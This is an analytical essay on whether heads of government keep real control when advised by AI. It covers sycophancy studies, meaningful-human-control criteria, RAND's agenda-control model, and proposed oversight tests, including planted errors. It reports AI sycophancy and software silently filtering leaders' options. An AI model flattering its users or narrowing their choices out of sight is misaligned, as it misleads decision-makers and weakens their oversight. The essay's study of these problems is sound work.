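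A personal ruler can dismiss or imprison anyone in the state, so his subordinates are afraid to bring him bad news. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American researchers interviewed Saddam Hussein's commanders and found that they had lied to him about the condition of his forces. Threats of punishment don't affect software, so rulers like Saddam have an even stronger reason than elected leaders to want its advice.

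Leaders who use AI may still not hear the truth. A system that read the false reports of Saddam's commanders would have summarised them faithfully, and the engineers who maintained it would have been as frightened as the commanders. AI may also repeat a ruler's own propaganda to him. *Resnica o AI*, an article in the Slovenian magazine *Moški svet*, reports on a 2026 study in which models described governments with tight control of the media more favourably when users asked in the local language. This account is second-hand, but propaganda is a plausible explanation because models learn from whatever text is plentiful.

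A personal ruler also needs AI less as a scapegoat than an elected leader does, since he can blame a minister and dismiss him. He can gain more from citing AI as neutral support for his decisions, because he can prevent his opponents from asking a chatbot the same question. He probably fears foreign suppliers more. These arguments are based on incentives, and outsiders know very little about how such rulers use AI.

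### Flattery

Keren Yarhi-Milo's research showed how often leaders set their analysts aside, and she fears that AI will make this easier. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of AI amplifying leaders' biases and "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with and praise its users.

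Presidents may be unusually open to sycophancy. *It seems rough to avoid sycophancy dynamics as president*, a comment on an internet forum, points out that presidents have to watch for saboteurs, which makes honest dissent look like disloyalty, and that they have won a long series of contests by trusting themselves. During the South Korean dispute, an opposition lawmaker said it was well known that Gemini gives people the answer they want if they press it, according to Segye Ilbo.

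Flattery can also reach a leader who has never used a chatbot. Official guidance often tells staff to describe the reader in their prompts, for instance by saying which minister a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch tried this with German politicians from the centre-left and the centre-right. In one test, changing the politician's name reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. This didn't happen every time, and the tests were small. But a minister who read that briefing would have had no way to know that her name had affected it.

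The best experiment on flattery is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to flatter them more.

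The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, but on average it still moved them away from that inclination. The gap between the choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest amount. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. A more flattering version weakened the effect, but the gap was still no wider than among people who decided without a chatbot. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

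Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. The chatbot made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. This finding counts against the simplest version of Yarhi-Milo's warning, in which a leader asks a question and the AI repeats her own opinion.

This evidence counts for less when a leader's opinion is firmer than a participant's. Participants had formed their opinions minutes earlier and had no reputation at stake, while a president may have defended hers in public for years. She may also ask for advice only after she has decided, as Lee says he did, when the answer can no longer affect the decision. People testing their own theories may be at more risk of having AI reinforce them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research from 2026 in which AI seemed to strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already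 believes, in a classic puzzle where people guess a hidden rule. Working out what a rival government intends is closer to that puzzle than to dividing money with a stranger.

The chatbot in the experiment also drew people with different instincts towards similar choices and made them more confident, even on questions with no correct answer. Advisers who consult the same model may therefore sound surer when they agree, though their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

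A leader can protect herself against flattery from AI fairly easily. She can ask questions without revealing her own view, have her staff leave her name out, and have someone else ask for the best opposing case. Kristersson did something like this when he asked whether his government should do the complete opposite.

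## How to tell real control from nominal control

A president can sensibly hide her opinion from an AI system and ask it for the opposing case, but these precautions don't show whether she still controls her decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and mathematicians have proposed criteria that might show this. Most of them had weapons or committees in mind, so their criteria need adjusting to fit a head of government reading a briefing.

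### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may know too little, be unable to cope under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

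The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tie moral responsibility to whether a person's behaviour responds to reasons. Someone terrified of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger, and still be unable to do it. Her behaviour doesn't respond to that reason, so she lacks the kind of control that would make her blameworthy for not helping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines acting together, and set two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

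A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change when the facts or the relevant people's moral reasons changed. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a tennis final that Roger Federer is about to win. You leave to make coffee, return to see him serving for the match, and switch off, sure of his victory. But rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing last year's final. Federer does win later, so your belief is true, but it does not track the result, because you would have held it even if he had lost.

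The chatbot in the Chinese ship case failed to track the facts, since it reported nuclear components that weren't there. A system can also give correct answers without tracking what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. An AI adviser that had learned to treat threats made before an election as bluffs could look just as accurate until a rival made such a threat and intended to carry it out.

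The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, deploy or use the system, who both understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is not met, for example, if programmers know a system's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the system.

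Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's comes from the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots, who should find out before a flight, or have someone check for them, whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, a president who never asked before a crisis whether her staff could challenge an AI assessment would be partly responsible if she could not challenge one during it. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

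Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control can both hold without the leader being in control. They allow the system to track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the person using it. Suppose a supplier trains a model never to suggest attacks on power stations, and an engineer there understands and endorses that policy. The engineer, not the leader, then has meaningful control of the model. A test of the leader's authority needs narrower conditions. The system must track her reasons, or those of the citizens she acts for, and she must be able to reach someone who understands it before she has to decide.

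It also matters which of a leader's reasons the system follows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the most immediate reasons perfectly and fail to track more distant ones. A planner who asks for ways to stop an attack may get three good ones that don't serve the prime minister's larger aim of avoiding a war. The paper also discusses the argument that a system should respond to the reasons its user ought to act on, not merely to whatever motivates her. A chatbot that flattered a leader because she wanted it to would fail that standard, since it would be following her wishes rather than her duties.

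The two conditions are also hard to measure. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified general properties that engineers could use to apply them in different settings. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts them to scientific research, treats control as a matter of degree and holds that the tracking condition isn't met if scientists cannot establish that a result meets their standards. This stricter reading suits a leader better, because an opaque assessment may be right even if she has no way to know it.

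### Control over advice

Software that only advises already leaves the decision to a person, so it can seem to need no further safeguard. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, disagree. They adapt a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons, and ask that people who use AI decision-support systems be in a position to do four things:

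- assess whether the system's findings are true
- form considered judgments about its recommendations
- estimate what would happen if they acted on them
- filter the information and advice it provides

A government can find out that it fails this criterion before anything goes wrong. In the case of the Chinese ship, the commanders didn't know that a chatbot had produced the finding, so they would have failed even if the cargo had turned out to be nuclear.

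Amoroso and colleagues recommend three steps to meet the criterion. Designers should build systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and don't overload them with information. Armed forces should spell out who is responsible for what along the chain of command. Training should teach people to question a system's output as well as operate it, and should counter the habit of accepting advice only when it confirms what they already thought. These steps are sensible, but a government could take all three and still not know whether its leader can judge an assessment.

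They also doubt that AI will give leaders more time after a missile warning, because someone has to check what it has detected. If AI lengthened a ten-minute window to 14 minutes, and officers needed five minutes to check the detection, the president would have nine left. A measure of control therefore has to count the time left after checking.

### RAND's three measures

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, tries to measure loss of control mathematically. It uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking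 how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

Suppose a war cabinet of five ministers decides by majority. Any three ministers can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ministers | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three ministers and two AI systems with votes | 10 | 3 | 1 |
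| Three ministers, with two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, only the composition of the coalitions has changed, so counting them and their members would not reveal the difference. The change in the third row would not show up if we checked only whether the members were human. Moon and Boudreaux call these two processes AI enfranchisement and human disenfranchisement. In their model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

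That end point is less alarming for a head of government than it sounds. An American president is already the only person who can order a nuclear strike, so she is by herself the one minimal coalition for that decision, with or without AI. The measures suit cabinets and parliaments better than an office in which the law has already concentrated power.

Moon and Boudreaux's remaining process, agenda control, fits a president much better. The AI has no vote but shapes which options people see. If software alone determines which options reach the president, she can call the rival leader only if the software lists that option. The coalition needed for the call is then, in effect, the president and the software, even though the law mentions only the president. An analyst can see this only by counting the options that never reached her. Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible"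 for that reason in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

The model identifies things governments can measure, but it doesn't show that any government has lost control. RAND is still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. In the meantime, he suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. Decision time and the range of tasks are useful measures, but the override rate can mislead.

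### Why counting refusals proves little

Suppose an AI system answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 180 right. Leader A overrules it 20 times, choosing at random. Leader B also overrules it 20 times, but she has a good idea of when it is wrong. Leader C always accepts its answer.

| | Leader A | Leader B | Always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overruled | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
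| Correct answers spoiled, out of 180 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Final answers correct | 164 (82%) | 188 (94%) | 180 (90%) |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of correct answers approved | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Leaders A and B both overrule 10 per cent of the answers, yet B improves on the system and A does worse than if she had approved every answer. The last two rows show that Leader A approves wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones, so her approval doesn't depend on whether the advice is good.

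A falling rate of overruling is hardly better evidence. If the system improved until it got 196 of the 200 right, and Leader B still caught 70 per cent of its errors and wrongly rejected one correct answer in 30, she would overrule it about nine times instead of 20, although her judgment was unchanged. Aghion and Tirole's formula for real authority raises the same doubt, since very different leaders can overrule their advisers equally often.

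Nobody can fill in the last two rows without knowing which answers were wrong, and real crises rarely reveal this. Real crises are also too few to provide enough errors. If a system is wrong in one crisis out of ten and a president faces two in her term, there is an 81 per cent chance that it makes no error for her to catch.

Umpires can plant errors in an exercise, say five false assessments among 20 sound ones. A leader who catches 70 per cent of errors, like B, would catch at least three of the five about 84 per cent of the time. A leader who catches 10 per cent, like A, would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Five errors are therefore enough to tell A from B, but too few to distinguish leaders of similar skill. The sound assessments matter as well, because a leader who rejected everything would catch all five errors. People who expect planted errors also look harder for them, so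 umpires would get a more accurate result by planting a few in ordinary briefings, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them.

Umpires could also ask leaders how much in control they felt. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares the behaviour of drivers in partly automated cars with the drivers' own reports. Driving is very different from diplomacy, but the same comparison would be useful for leaders. If Leader A felt as much in control as Leader B, a leader's own assurance that she is in control would not be reliable evidence.

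### Five practical tests

The criteria suggest five things that a leader with real control should be able to do, with the help of her staff.

One test of real control is whether a leader can defend a decision without citing the AI system. After a decision in an exercise, someone who hasn't seen the AI assessment questions her for ten minutes. She may cite cables, photographs, conversations and her own priorities, but not the system's estimate that something is 85 per cent likely. A leader who learns quickly could pass by repeating the system's arguments. To prevent this, she could write down her view before the briefing, much as Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything. She should still be allowed to cite facts established by well-tested instruments, such as a missile's course tracked by radar.

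**Getting a second assessment in time.** In an exercise, umpires give the staff a deadline to get another reading of the evidence from people who haven't seen the first one. The staff fail if they return a summary from the same model under a different heading, or if an excellent paper arrives an hour late. Nobody could pass this test during a ten-minute missile warning, so in that case umpires should check whether other people had examined the system's likely errors beforehand.

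Exercises can test whether a leader is able to change the question being asked. In the imagined border crisis, nobody asked why the brigades had moved. Umpires could write a scenario in which the best option lies outside the original question, then see whether the leader can get the question changed and answered before the deadline. Some of the staff could also list options without using the software. Comparing the two lists would show what the software had left out, and is probably the easiest way to detect agenda control.

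A leader always has the formal authority to reject the system's recommendation, but her real control depends on whether she can bear the consequences. An exercise can show whether planners have prepared an alternative and how long she has to refuse before aircraft take off. It can't reproduce an ally's anger or a lost election, so it will make refusal look easier than it is. For lower-ranking officials, personnel records may be more revealing than exercises. If people who wrongly overrode the system lost promotions and people who wrongly followed it did not, their colleagues will have noticed that overriding it is riskier for their careers.

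A ministry can test its control by working for a week without the system, preferably in a quiet week rather than during a crisis exercise. It switches the software off one office at a time and produces its normal briefings, while managers record what was late, what was worse and what nobody knew how to do. Moon and Boudreaux recommend something similar, urging organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A ministry could pass for years because its older officials still remember how they used to work, so the test should include an office staffed by recent recruits.

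Governments could therefore use crisis exercises now to test whether a leader can defend, reassess and reframe a decision. These exercises could test refusal only in part, and the week without software could be run as a separate drill. Presidents and prime ministers often send deputies to exercises, and a deputy's good result is not evidence that the leader would do as well.

### Targeting officers in Gaza

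The tests are easier to judge when applied to a real case. Amoroso and colleagues discuss investigations published in 2023 and 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call into AI systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to list bombing targets in Gaza. The case is relevant because officers reviewed the lists, could reject any entry, and formally approved the targets. However, the account rests on anonymous sources, and it concerns officers approving targets rather than a prime minister deciding on war.

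The table lists these officers alongside American leaders who relied on the 2002 estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The claim reached those leaders without any AI.

| Test | Israeli officers, as sources described them | American leaders and the Iraqi plants |
|---|---|---|
| Defend it without citing the source | No. Some spent about 20 seconds per target, mainly to check that it was a man | No. They depended on what the agencies told them |
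| Get a second assessment in time | No. One source said there was no time to look deeply | Partly. They had five months, but some allies shared the mistake |
| Change the question | Unclear. They received a finished list | Yes, though nobody asked how many people had seen the plants |
| Refuse at a bearable cost | Doubtful. They felt judged by how many targets they produced | Yes, as far as the plants were concerned, since they could have dropped the claim |
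| Work for a week without it | Yes, but far more slowly | Yes, without that one source, but not without the agencies |

The last entry for the officers is an inference. A source said that the targeting division had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At the old pace, a week without software would yield about one target instead of 700. The officers may have known how to do the work by hand, but their superiors would hardly have accepted so few targets.

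According to the investigations, about 10 per cent of the people the system marked were marked by mistake, including some with little or no connection to militant groups. An officer who checked only the target's sex would catch almost no errors except when the system had marked a woman. Like Leader A, he would approve wrong entries nearly as often as correct ones.

Sources described new criteria from higher up that rewarded officers for approving more targets, so the shortage of time came from their superiors and doesn't show that the software had taken control. Some of the control the officers lost seems to have gone to the commanders who set the pace. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a similar case, in which a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. They conclude that such an attack may well be under meaningful human control, and that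 the commander is to blame. Amoroso and colleagues think Israel accepted that it would almost certainly hit people it had no right to attack.

A head of government who knew the error rate and chose the pace had real authority over the campaign, even though the officers had little over each target. If his commanders kept the error rate from him, he would fail the same tests as the officers.

American leaders before the invasion of Iraq failed one test and did only partly well on two others, with no software involved. A leader who can't defend a decision without citing her AI system may therefore have no less control than her predecessors, who couldn't have defended theirs without citing the CIA. To find out what AI changes, umpires would have to give the same scenario to two sets of teams, one with AI-assisted staff and one without. Suppose leaders with human briefers could defend 40 per cent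 of their decisions without naming the source, and leaders with AI could defend 30 per cent. AI would then account for ten of the 70 percentage points by which the second group fell short of 100 per cent.

The group without AI would need analysts who can still do the work unaided. In ten years there may be fewer of them, and a comparison made then would understate what AI had changed. Governments would do better to record the results of unaided analysts now.
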